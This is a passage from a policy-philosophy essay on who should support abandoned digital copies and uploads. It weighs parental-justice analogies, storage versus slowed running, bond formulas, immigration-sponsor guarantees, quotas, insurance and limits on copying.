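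The owners of an A-corp would normally risk only what they had invested. A firm might therefore set one up with just enough money for a month's electricity and have it start a thousand copies. Courts can already make owners pay personally if they give a company too little money for what it does, and Arbel and colleagues want courts to be strict with owners who abuse A-corps.

The proposal needs bigger changes if the copies have rights. The AIs inside an A-corp would have no legal identity, so a copy couldn't own wages or sue if it lost its electricity, though the A-corp could let it use some resources for its own purposes. Arbel and colleagues also expect badly run A-corps to run out of money and computing power and "die". If the AIs inside are people, they may die too, and a large fine for one copy's fraud could leave a hundred innocent ones without computing power. To protect the copies,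 the law would have to let each one claim its subsistence before the A-corp paid its other debts.

The lawyer would also need a human to own her A-corp, which is odd because she may have been human herself a year ago. A better rule would let uploads own A-corps too, as long as the registry could identify them.

A thief would probably run his stolen copies outside the system. Arbel and colleagues expect AIs without a well-funded A-corp to have trouble buying computing power, because sellers would prefer customers they could take to court. This would discourage theft, but it could also kill its victims, the stolen copies. They also suggest that businesses might share liability if they deal with an AI without checking its credentials. If the law applied this to subsistence, a data centre that rented computers to the thief without checking would owe part of the copies' upkeep, and it would be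 much easier to find than the thief.

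## What is a copy owed if its maker does not pay?

Suppose Fred and Wilma lose their jobs and savings when Pebbles is four, or gamble the money away and leave town without her. Almost nobody in the debate over parental justice thinks Pebbles should go hungry in either case.

Arneson (2014), in *What Do We Owe to Poor Families?*, describes one possible exception, a robust libertarian view on which only the people responsible for a child's existence have a duty to provide for her, and nobody else has to step in if they fail. He also describes a milder version, on which other people must provide for the child if her parents don't. He sets both aside without comment, but the milder version is close to what most defenders of Parents Pay seem to accept.

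### Who comes second?

Parents Pay, Society Pays and Kids Pay are views about who has what Tomlin calls the primary duty, the duty to pay first. If whoever has that duty doesn't pay, others, such as the state, may have a secondary duty to step in.

Other copies, instead of the state, could support a copy whose maker does not pay. In a footnote, Tomlin mentions Dworkin's idea of children insuring themselves against having parents who can't provide for them. The insurance is hypothetical, but it offers a way to estimate how much each person might owe. If one child in twenty had such parents and supporting that child cost 100 units, each child would owe about 5 units, presumably as an adult. Copies could share the cost in the same way, but they had no more say in one another's creation than Barney did, and many of them would be poorer than he is.

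Hodgson says that a follower of Rawls may find it misguided to treat children's claims of justice as mainly claims against their parents rather than against society as a whole. If society owes Pebbles an upbringing from the start, feeding her is its own duty, and it should watch for trouble before she misses a meal. Watching early matters even more for a copy, which stops the moment its power goes off.

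Somebody still has to act first. Arneson imagines a swimmer drowning off a crowded beach. Everyone has a duty to attempt a rescue if nobody else does. Once someone capable sets out, the others can stay on the beach, but they must share the costs and help if the rescuer needs it. Arneson argues that non-parents likewise owe help to parents, who he thinks are carrying out a duty everyone shares to produce a next generation. The same reasoning applies if Betty hears Pebbles, an abandoned child, crying and takes her in. The rest of the town then owes Betty a share of the cost of feeding her.

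The company that owns the computer a copy runs on is usually best placed to rescue the copy. It is the first to know that nobody has paid, and it can keep the copy alive by leaving the machine on. It should do so while it asks others to contribute, but making the company bear the whole cost would be unfair unless it also counts as the maker.

### Do parents wrong the people who step in?

In *The Value in Procreation*, Tim Meijers (2020) considers a couple who can't afford everything their child will need, in a society where everyone started with a fair share. If they have the child anyway, either her needs go unmet or other people have to meet them. It would be wrong to leave her in need, so the others must pay. On the anti-sharing view, the couple have treated those others unjustly. Someone can consistently believe that he must help feed the child and that her parents should never have put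 him in this position.

Meijers quotes Casal and Williams on parents who don't care how their decisions to have children affect anyone else. Legislators might want to tax such parents more heavily, but a higher tax on Fred and Wilma would leave less money for their daughter Pebbles, and justice to her may rule it out. Casal and Williams add that the parents are still open to criticism, even if legislators spare them the tax for Pebbles's sake.

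Meijers thinks the criticism depends on how valuable it is to have children. If having children is just another plan in life, like mountaineering or catamaran sailing, a couple who do it at other people's expense have behaved badly. He argues that it has a special value, which even liberals who stay neutral between ways of life can recognise, so a poor couple's reasons for having a child might outweigh the cost to others. A firm that made copies to sell their work and then ran out of money can hardly use this defence.

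In an example of Elford's, a villager drains the well, and everyone in the village, including the villager, goes without water. They are all worse off than the day before, but none is worse off than anyone else. Similarly, Fred and Wilma may now be much poorer than Barney, so he can't object that they are better off than he is. He has to argue instead that they had no right to impose the cost on him.

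Arneson doubts that Barney's share was ever entirely his. He imagines four people who own the whole Earth in equal parts. If two of them have children, he thinks the other two can't insist on keeping a quarter of the planet each, because their shares were only provisional and came with a duty to make room for new people. But he accepts that parents might wrong others when adding people is wrong. His reply is therefore a much stronger defense of making a copy that people had reason to want than of making a million copies that nobody could support.

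### What can the parents pay back?

If Fred and Wilma turn out to have money, the state can recover what it spent on Pebbles. If they repay it with interest, Barney ends up about as well off as if they had paid on time.

Other losses are harder to repair. In Hodgson's taxi example, you can refund your neighbour's fare, but you can't give her back a meeting she missed. Likewise, if Pebbles was hungry for three months before anyone noticed, repaying the state doesn't make up for the hunger. Repayment also doesn't settle who is to blame. Parents may owe money through no fault of their own, for example because they lost everything in an accident, while those who gambled it away deserve blame even if they repay it all.

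Sometimes the state shouldn't try to recover the full amount. Thoma (2012), in *Luck Egalitarianism and Procreation*, gives the example of parents disadvantaged by an unequal society. Collecting money while Pebbles still lives at home also raises Casal and Williams's problem, because she may go without as a result. The state could wait to collect until she has grown up.

### What if the maker is bankrupt, missing or dead?

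Vallentyne points out that grown children who injure someone may die, disappear or run out of money before they compensate the victim. The same can happen to the maker of a copy.

If the maker has died, her estate can pay. Suppose the lawyer dies when a fire destroys her computer. She leaves 450 units, a bank loan of 400, and a new copy that needs 100 before it can support itself. If the estate must by law pay the bank first, the copy gets only 50. If it must pay the copy first, the bank gets 350 and the public pays nothing. Paying the copy first seems better, since a bank can choose its borrowers and spread its losses over many loans.

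A bankrupt firm may leave hundreds of copies and little of value except the computers they run on, which its creditors will want to sell. The public may have to rent or buy those computers to keep the copies running, and could try to recover the money from any owners who took assets out of the firm before it failed. If nobody can find the maker, the public has to pay now and keep its claim against him in case he is found later.

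Casal and Williams's point about taxing parents also applies to a maker who has ten copies and stops paying for one. A large fine might leave the maker unable to support the other nine. A firm that is still paying dividends doesn't have this excuse, because it could use that money to pay the fine.

### Full speed, slow speed or storage

Pebbles needs about the same amount of food whoever pays, but a copy costs much less to maintain if it runs slowly or not at all. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that the main costs of running an upload are computing hardware and memory. An upload at half speed needs about half the computing power but just as much memory. Slowing down therefore saves a lot at first, but much less once memory is most of the cost.

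The table uses invented numbers for a copy that costs 100 units a year at human speed, including 1 unit for memory.

| Speed | Cost per year | Time the copy experiences per year |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 100 | 12 months |
| One-half | 50.5 | 6 months |
| One-tenth | 10.9 | 5 weeks |
| One-hundredth | 2 | 4 days |
| Stored | 1 | None |

These numbers may overstate the cost of memory. In his later book about uploads, *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that the cost of running an upload is probably proportional to its speed, down to at least a millionth of human speed. If so, storage would cost almost nothing compared with running an upload at human speed. Alexander and Simon, however, call the cost of storing data far from trivial.

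Running a copy slowly costs slightly more for the same amount of experience. At a tenth of human speed, the copy takes ten years to experience one year, and that year of experience costs 109 units instead of 100 because its memory must be stored for all ten years. The main advantage is that the public can spread out the payments, which helps if money is short now or hardware will be cheaper later.

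The copy wouldn't feel slow to itself, but an hour's meeting with a client would seem to last six minutes. It could hardly work as a lawyer, and its friends would age ten years for every year it experienced. It would probably do better to run at full speed for one day a week and spend the other six in storage. This would cost about 15 units a year, the same as running all week at one-seventh speed. The copy could have ordinary conversations on its day awake, and seven copies could share one computer by each using it on a different day.

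### Is storage enough?

Alexander and Simon propose that AI systems which count as persons would have a right to "continuity of existence". This right would protect them from permanent deletion and let them keep a persistent state and a single identity over time. They argue that a pause doesn't violate it as long as somebody preserves the system's weights and current state. A pause does restrict the system's liberty, its right to be active in the world, but the law can limit liberty more easily. They suggest that the right to continued existence might also include access to energy, much as humans have rights to food and water, but they don't commit to this.

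The public's duty to an abandoned copy depends heavily on that open question. If the copy has a right to energy, storage leaves part of its claim unmet. If it has no such right, the public could store it for 1 unit a year and, at least for a while, respect its right to continued existence. But Alexander and Simon also say that a suspension that becomes permanent is equivalent to deletion, and that the right to continued existence may require regular reviews, so the public couldn't simply leave the copy in storage.

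Their argument is about systems that might be dangerous, where a pause protects people from serious harm. An abandoned copy threatens nobody, and saving 99 units a year is a much weaker reason to take away someone's liberty. They also cite the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids imprisonment for debt, and in this case the debt isn't the copy's own.

Alexander and Simon compare a paused system to a person in dreamless sleep and say it doesn't give up any future opportunities. That is believable if the pause lasts a weekend, but after forty years in storage, the lawyer's copy would wake to find its friends old or dead and its knowledge of the law badly out of date.

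Storage also falls short of subsistence, because it only preserves the possibility that the copy will live later. Tomlin assumes that children are owed what they need for at least a minimally decent life. Permanent storage would not meet that standard for a copy, because the copy would have no further life.

Nobody can safely freeze a child like Pebbles until her parents find work, so somebody has to feed her today. If a hospital could do this, people might accept it for a few days during a famine, but surely not for thirty years to keep taxes down. A stored copy can always wait another year, which makes storage useful in an emergency but also makes it easy to leave the copy there.

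Someone also has to keep paying for the storage. Alexander and Simon point out that Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. A promise like this would do little for an abandoned copy. It could lapse when the company failed, which is when the copy would most need it. Every instance of a model also shares the same weights, so preserving them wouldn't save what a particular instance had learned and remembered since it started.

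### How long should a copy have to wait?

Suppose a bankrupt firm leaves 1,000 copies. Each could support itself after running at full speed for a year, and the public has 10,000 units a year to spend on them. The public could run about 90 copies in the first year and store the rest. As copies found work, it could wake others, and the last ones would start in the eleventh year.

The same money would run all 1,000 copies at one-eleventh of human speed. After eleven years, each copy would have experienced one year, as would the last copies in the queue. But the slow copies probably couldn't have held jobs, so the public would still be supporting all of them. Most of the copies in the queue would by then have been earning their own living for years.

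If a copy can soon support itself, the public seems to owe it the full running cost for a limited time. If there isn't enough money to run every copy at once, some may have to wait in storage, with a date for waking them. A copy that can't earn a living needs lasting support. One day a week at full speed might be the least that still counts as a life, though a rich society should provide more. Even a very poor society should try to pay for storage rather than delete a copy, because deletion is permanent.

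### Would a cheap fallback invite makers to abandon copies?

If the public always looks after abandoned copies, people may make more copies and then stop paying for them. This resembles Vallentyne's worry that someone could impoverish everyone else by creating millions of clones.

Offering abandoned copies as little as possible would do little to deter abandonment. A maker who cares only about money saves 100 units a year by abandoning a copy, whether the public then runs it at full speed or stores it. Treating abandoned copies worse discourages only the makers who care what happens to their copies, and they are the least likely to abandon them. Similarly, few people today would defend underfeeding orphans to make parents more responsible.

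Storage may even make abandonment easier. A maker who would never delete a copy might be comfortable leaving it in storage, and a government that spends only 1 unit a year storing it may not bother to look for him. The government could charge him the full 100 units a year while the copy is in storage and put the other 99 towards waking it. If it caught only half of such makers, it would have to charge those it caught 200 units a year to cancel out what makers could expect to gain by abandoning their copies.

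Storage gives the public a way to cope with the kind of disaster Vallentyne describes. If someone abandoned a million copies, it would cost 100 million units a year to run them all at full speed but only 1 million to store them. A society that couldn't afford to run them at full speed might still be able to store them, and wouldn't have to choose between ruining itself and letting a million people die. It would still have to find the money to wake them, and it couldn't recover that money from a maker who had nothing left. That is a good reason to secure the money before he makes any copies.

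## Could makers be made to pay in advance?

Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could pour garden debris into a biochemical reactor and have a baby every few minutes. They think human societies would probably restrict how fast people could reproduce. Without a limit, any welfare system would soon go bankrupt if at least some people made enormous numbers of children they couldn't support.

A few such people would be enough. A reactor that produced a baby every five minutes would make 105,120 babies a year. Blazar and colleagues estimate that raising an American child costs $502,152, including schooling and the value of parents' time. At that figure, raising all the babies made in one year would cost roughly $53 billion.

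Shulman and Bostrom suggest two kinds of law. One could require prospective parents to post a bond, a deposit large enough to meet their offspring's needs, before creating them. The other could have the government issue a limited number of reproductive permits. Both would apply before the child exists, when the parent can still decide not to go ahead.

### From reactors to copies

To judge a rule for digital minds, Shulman and Bostrom ask whether we could endorse it for non-digital minds in analogous circumstances. For copying, the test works roughly like this:

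1. If humans could make a baby every few minutes, it would be acceptable to require a bond or a permit first.
2. Digital minds can multiply at least as fast, given enough hardware.
3. What a mind runs on makes no difference to its moral status.
4. So it may be acceptable to require a bond or a permit for copies too.

The threat of bankruptcy is itself a good reason to accept the first step, because a bankrupt welfare system fails the reactor babies along with everyone else. A guess about what societies would do is not enough support, because frightened legislatures often pass unjust laws.

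The test also rules out laws that would let a maker delete a copy when the bond ran out, since nobody would let the owner of a reactor kill a baby for that reason. A law that restricted only digital minds would fail the test because humans and firms can make copies too.

### How large would the bond be?

Shulman and Bostrom don't work out the size of a bond, but it is easy to calculate. Let c be the cost of a year's subsistence today, r the continuous interest rate, and g the continuous rate at which computing gets cheaper. After t years, subsistence will cost c × e^(−gt) a year. Money deposited today will have grown by a factor of e^(rt), so each future moment requires a deposit of c × e^(−(r+g)t) now. Adding these deposits over all future time gives a bond of c/(r + g).

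If c is 1,000, r is 4 percent and computing never gets cheaper, the bond is 25,000, which earns 1,000 a year in interest forever. If computing costs fall at 20 percent a year (g), the bond is only about 4,170. The bond for T years of support is the bond for permanent support multiplied by 1 − e^(−(r+g)T).

| Change in computing costs per year | Bond for 5 years | Bond for 10 years | Bond without end |
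|---|---|---|---|
| Rise of 2% | 4,758 | 9,063 | 50,000 |
| No change | 4,532 | 8,242 | 25,000 |
| Fall of 6% | 3,935 | 6,321 | 10,000 |
| Fall of 20% | 2,912 | 3,789 | 4,167 |
| Fall of 40% | 2,021 | 2,245 | 2,273 |

The endless bond is 22 times as large in the top row as in the bottom one, and it is hard to know which row to use. The research group Epoch AI estimates that computing performance per dollar in AI chips has grown by about 49 percent a year since 2023, a continuous rate of about 40 percent. But until mid-2024 it grew by only 6 percent a year. A regulator would have asked for a bond of about 10,000 based on the early figures, but only about 2,300 after waiting until the end of 2025.

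Epoch AI's figures are for buying chips, but many makers would rent them, and rents can rise even while chips improve. Scott (2026) reports in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* that the cloud company raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17 to 21 percent in October. If costs rose faster than the interest rate forever, no finite bond would be enough. One price rise doesn't show that costs will do this, but it illustrates why a bond shouldn't depend on costs falling steadily.

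The 1,000 units are also invented. At the price given in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), renting one H100, a widely used AI chip, costs about $24,000 a year. If a copy needed exactly one, its endless bond would be about $600,000 if costs never fell and $55,000 if they fell by 40 percent a year. The higher figure is more than it costs to raise a child. Nobody knows how many chips a copy would need, and *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom give little argument for their view that digital minds will be cheap to sustain.

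If the regulator guesses wrong, the copy suffers most. If the maker posts a bond of 4,167 because everyone expects costs to fall by 20 percent a year, and they don't fall at all, the money runs out after about four and a half years. A bond that is too large does less damage, because the regulator can return what the copy doesn't need.

A five-year bond depends much less on the forecast, since the largest figure in that column is only about 2.4 times the smallest. The regulator could review the bond every year and ask for more if costs had not fallen. But a bankrupt maker can't add to it, and after five years the public bears the risk.

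### Fast copies need much larger bonds

A fast copy costs more to run than a slow one. Shulman and Bostrom cite Hanson's estimate that cost stays roughly proportional to speed, even well above human speed. The next table uses that estimate with 4 percent interest and a 20 percent yearly fall in costs, and leaves out the cost of memory.

| Speed | Cost in the first year | Bond without end | Bond for 100 years of experience |
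|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of human speed | 100 | 417 | 417 |
| Human speed | 1,000 | 4,167 | 4,167 |
| 10 times | 10,000 | 41,667 | 37,887 |
| 100 times | 100,000 | 416,667 | 88,905 |

The fastest copy lives its hundred years in one calendar year. That leaves almost no time for the bond to earn interest or for hardware to get cheaper, so those years cost 21 times as much as they would at human speed.

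Hanson says that interest rates would seem smaller to fast uploads. But he suggests that if fast uploads could increase their wealth as quickly as they think, market interest rates would rise with their speed. At ten times human speed and 40 percent interest, a copy would need 10,000/0.4, or 25,000 units, even if hardware never got cheaper, which is the same amount a copy at human speed would need at 4 percent.

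The law could require makers to post a bond that covers the cost of running a copy at human speed, and let them pay extra to run it faster. If the extra money ran out, the copy would slow to human speed instead of stopping. This would still be a serious loss for a copy whose friends all lived at ten times that speed.

### The guarantee that immigration sponsors sign

The United States already requires most Americans who sponsor a relative for immigration to sign an affidavit of support. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements for sponsor's affidavit of support*, the affidavit is a contract to keep the immigrant's income at or above 125 percent of the federal poverty line.

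The sponsor normally proves that he can afford this with three years of tax returns, though savings can count too. If his income is too low, someone else can sign and share the liability. The immigrant can sue him for support. If she receives benefits meant for people with low incomes, the agency that paid them must ask him to repay the money, and it can sue if he refuses. He doesn't have to repay some benefits, including school lunches and immunisations, so the public still bears some of the cost.

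According to the State Department's *Step 4*, the sponsor's responsibility usually ends when the immigrant becomes a citizen or is credited with 40 quarters of work, which normally takes ten years. A similar rule for copies would release the maker after the copy had supported itself for long enough. The public would then bear the risk of a later fall in wages, but it would already have collected ten years of taxes from the copy.

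The income an immigrant's sponsor needs depends on the size of his household, which by law includes everyone else he has sponsored, so each additional immigrant raises the amount. A similar rule would have to apply to makers of copies, because otherwise someone with enough savings to support one copy could use the same savings to guarantee support for a thousand.

But a sponsor only promises to pay, and the maker of a thousand copies may be bankrupt when payment is due. American law also allows bonds. Under guidance from the immigration agency USCIS (2026), officers who would refuse an applicant only because she is likely to depend on public support may invite her to post one. They set the amount by considering how much government assistance she might receive over the next five years. She can post cash or use a surety bond, in which an approved company promises to pay.

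These bonds seem to have been rare. A notice in the Federal Register estimated that ten people would fill in the form. They may become more common. The State Department's *Public Charge Bonds for Immigrant Visa Applicants* (2026) describes a pilot programme that lets consular officers require bonds from some applicants abroad.

Refusing permission to make a copy is easier to justify than refusing entry to an immigrant. An immigrant who can't find a sponsor already exists and may have to live apart from her family. If a maker can't post a bond, the copy is never made, though the maker may lose a chance to have a descendant.

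A copy can't sue anyone after its computer stops, so it would also need a remedy more automatic than a lawsuit. The bond could pay the company that runs the computer as soon as the maker misses a payment. The maker shouldn't be able to recover the bond from the copy's wages, because the copy would then start life in debt.

### Quotas, taxes and insurance

A quota limits the number of copies but doesn't set aside any money for them. If the government allows a thousand copies and all their makers go bankrupt, the public has to support all thousand copies. But the public knows the largest number it might have to support, even if everyone's forecast of computing costs is wrong. A quota can also prevent problems that bonds don't, such as a rich candidate making a million copies to vote for him.

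Somebody has to decide who gets the permits. Giving every person the same number seems fair, but the population can keep growing if new copies receive permits too. If people can sell their permits, firms will probably buy most of them. Some participants in *Futures with Digital Minds* mentioned limiting how fast people produce digital minds. This would let the population grow while giving legislators time to see whether copies could find work.

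Hanson thinks politicians who felt forced to act would do better to tax uploads and copies than to forbid them. He expects total wealth to grow more slowly with the tax, but still faster than in a world with no uploads. He would give the money to people who would otherwise lose out, so his tax wouldn't provide for the copies. The government could instead charge makers once, when they make a copy, and use the money to support abandoned copies. But a maker who paid this tax would have less reason to care what happens to the copy than one who posted a bond, because only the bond is returned if the copy does well.

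Hanson also warns that especially heavy taxes on uploads might be unwise. He thinks groups closely integrated into a society rarely revolt, and that the best way to keep the peace is to let uploads live, work and trade with everyone else. His warning is a reason to charge everyone who makes copies, including human owners of firms, rather than uploads as a group.

Compulsory insurance would cost most makers far less than a bond. If one copy in ten will need endless support, which costs 4,167 units, an insurer could cover each copy for about 417 units plus expenses. The insurer would also have a reason to investigate each copy's job prospects, and could charge more for a copy that was unlikely to find work.

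Insurance works well if copies fail independently. If an insurer covers a thousand copies of the same lawyer, it collects about 417,000 units. If legal wages collapse, all thousand may need support at once, which would cost about 4.2 million. The insurer would go bankrupt just when the copies needed it. Insurance therefore suits an upload who wants one descendant better than a firm that copies one worker many times. The firm should have to post most of the money itself.

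### Would only the rich be able to copy themselves?

A firm with 4.2 million units could post endless bonds for a thousand copies, while an upload with savings of 3,000 couldn't post one. The American pilot raises the same concern. NOTUS's *Some Visa Applicants Could Pay Up to $250K in Bonds* reports that the pilot begins with applicants from the Dominican Republic, and credits the $250,000 figure to the Free Beacon. A State Department spokesperson said the bonds let applicants show they have access to the money they need to support themselves. Most families don't have access to $250,000, including many who would never need public support.

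A bond has a cost even when the government eventually repays it. If the lawyer could earn 10 percent on her savings and the bond pays 4 percent, a bond of 4,167 units costs her 250 units a year for as long as the government holds it.

We don't ask human parents for a deposit. If they had to put down the whole cost of a childhood before having a child, hardly anyone could have one. Parents can pay gradually because they have children slowly, and the public can usually afford to help the few who fail. An upload who makes one copy is in much the same position, so it is hard to justify asking her for the whole amount in advance. This argument doesn't apply to a firm that makes a thousand copies.

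Regulators could also ask for less when a copy is likely to earn a good living. American officers already consider an immigrant's age, health, family status, finances and skills when they judge whether she will need public support. But a copy's skills are worth less if a thousand other makers have copied the same person. Officials with wide discretion may also favour the minds they like. Law360's *Trump Admin. Faces New Suit Over Public Charge Rule* reports that the new American rule, which gives officers wider discretion, faces more than one lawsuit. A published formula would be less flexible, but a maker could check it before deciding to make a copy.

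### The record of limits on human births

Governments have done terrible things to control who has children. In the twentieth century, American states sterilised tens of thousands of people under eugenics laws. India sterilised millions during the Emergency of the 1970s, many of them under pressure, and Chinese officials enforced birth limits with forced abortions and sterilisations.

Many of these abuses involved control over people's bodies. Officials can't stop a pregnancy that has already begun without doing something to the pregnant woman, but they can stop someone from making a copy by refusing them the hardware, which is much less intrusive. Abuses of this kind are therefore a weaker objection to limits on copying, provided that officials act before the copy exists.

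If they act too late, the danger is at least as great. Deleting a copy because its maker had no permit would be killing someone for another person's offence. Milder penalties can also fall on the wrong person. In China, many children born outside the country's birth limits had no household registration, which made it hard for them to go to school or see a doctor. A copy made without a permit should have the same claim to electricity as any other, and the penalty should fall on whoever made it.

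Bostrom and Shulman suggest one exception, that copies from illegal mass replication might have less political power than similar minds, so that nobody gains by making them. This is easier to accept than denying them subsistence, because a million illegal copies could otherwise take over an election. But it still takes power from copies who did nothing wrong. If the illegal maker had to share a single vote with his copies, he would at least bear some of the loss.

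The eugenics laws went wrong partly because officials decided which kinds of people should exist. Bostrom and Shulman want regulations to prevent the creation of minds that wouldn't have good enough lives, whether because of how they are treated or how they are made. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests more specific standards, such as requiring that sentient digital minds can express their interests accurately and refuse tasks for good reasons. These standards protect the new mind, and a ban on designing minds that can't complain is very different from sterilising the poor. But a regulator could easily misuse the power to judge whose life would be good enough. A bond avoids most of this danger, because the regulator only has to estimate what the copy will cost.

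### What about secret copying?

Neither a bond nor a quota affects copies that the government can't find. Hanson thinks covert copying might happen even under a world government, perhaps with the help of cryptography. Without a world government or strong international agreements, he expects that some country would develop uploads even if others banned them. Makers could also go wherever the bond was lowest. Copies can travel as data, so a maker might create them abroad and bring them home the same day.

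Requiring a bond gives makers more reason to hide copies. If a maker saves 4,167 units by hiding a copy and has a 10 percent chance of getting caught, the penalty must be at least 41,670 units to cancel the expected gain. Many people who can't afford the bond couldn't pay the penalty either.

Bostrom and Shulman argue that society needs to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house digital minds, including privately owned computers. This could seriously invade people's privacy, so they describe a way to limit the intrusion. A digital mind could inspect a computer with full access, report only whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memories of the inspection. Its source code might be public so that everyone could check how it worked. They admit that cryptography might still make some things easier to hide.

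The inspector may itself be a person, in which case asking it to discard its memories after each inspection is not a trivial request. Inspecting private computers just to collect deposits would also be hard to justify. Preventing abuse is a better reason for inspections, because someone could imprison or torture a copy where nobody would ever see it. We let officials enter a home when they have good evidence of child abuse, but not to check whether the parents have saved enough for school.

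Some hidden copies could report themselves if they had a way to contact the outside world, but they would do this only if it was safe. If the law required deleting unlicensed copies, each of them would have a strong reason to help its maker hide it.

### Does speed justify limits that we reject for parents?

Bostrom and Shulman argue that because AIs can reproduce so quickly, a society that wanted to keep a universal safety net would soon have to regulate reproduction. Human births alone might also create that need, but only in the very long run. Hanson says the Hutterites, a religious group in North America, averaged nine children per family for a century. At that rate, with 25 years between generations, a group of 100 people would grow to a million in about 150 years. A hundred copies that doubled every day would reach a million in two weeks.

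No safety net could support either kind of growth forever, but over 150 years, children can choose smaller families than their parents did, and economies can grow. Two weeks may not be long enough for a legislature to meet. So a society can reasonably wait to see whether human families become a problem, but it needs a rule for copies before the growth starts.

*Questions about and Objections* argues that a government could avoid part of the problem by giving humans a higher basic income than digital minds. People with disabilities often receive extra benefits because they need more, and few people think this is unfair. The same reasoning would justify giving humans more if they cost more to keep alive. But if the number of copies keeps doubling, paying by need only delays the shortage, so there is still a reason for a limit.

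*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that many human rights don't make sense for digital beings. Reproductive liberty seems to make partial sense for them. It protects people's bodies from interference, which matters less for copying, but it also protects their choice to have a family, which an upload may value as much as anyone. Bostrom and Shulman propose adapting such freedoms, much as campaign finance laws restrict how billionaires and corporations use their freedom of speech. A billionaire under such a law can still speak in public like everyone else. By analogy, an upload should keep roughly the reproductive freedom that human parents have, but should not be free to make a million copies.

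The reactor example supports this too. A law against making a thousand babies in a reactor would still let the reactor's owner have a child in the ordinary way. An upload has no such alternative to copying, so a rule that blocked all copying without a bond would restrict her more than the reactor law restricts a human.

One solution is to let each person make one copy without a bond and require bonds for any others. New copies would have to wait, say, 25 years for their own exemption. Without the wait, each copy could immediately make another, and a chain that added one a minute would produce 1,440 copies a day. With it, if 100 people and their copies all used their exemptions, there would be 400 exempt copies by the end of a century. If each copy needed 100 units a year and earned nothing, together they would take 40,000 units a year, or 4 percent of a fund of 1,000,000. An upload running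 at a hundred times human speed would experience the wait as 2,500 years, but she could slow down or post a bond.
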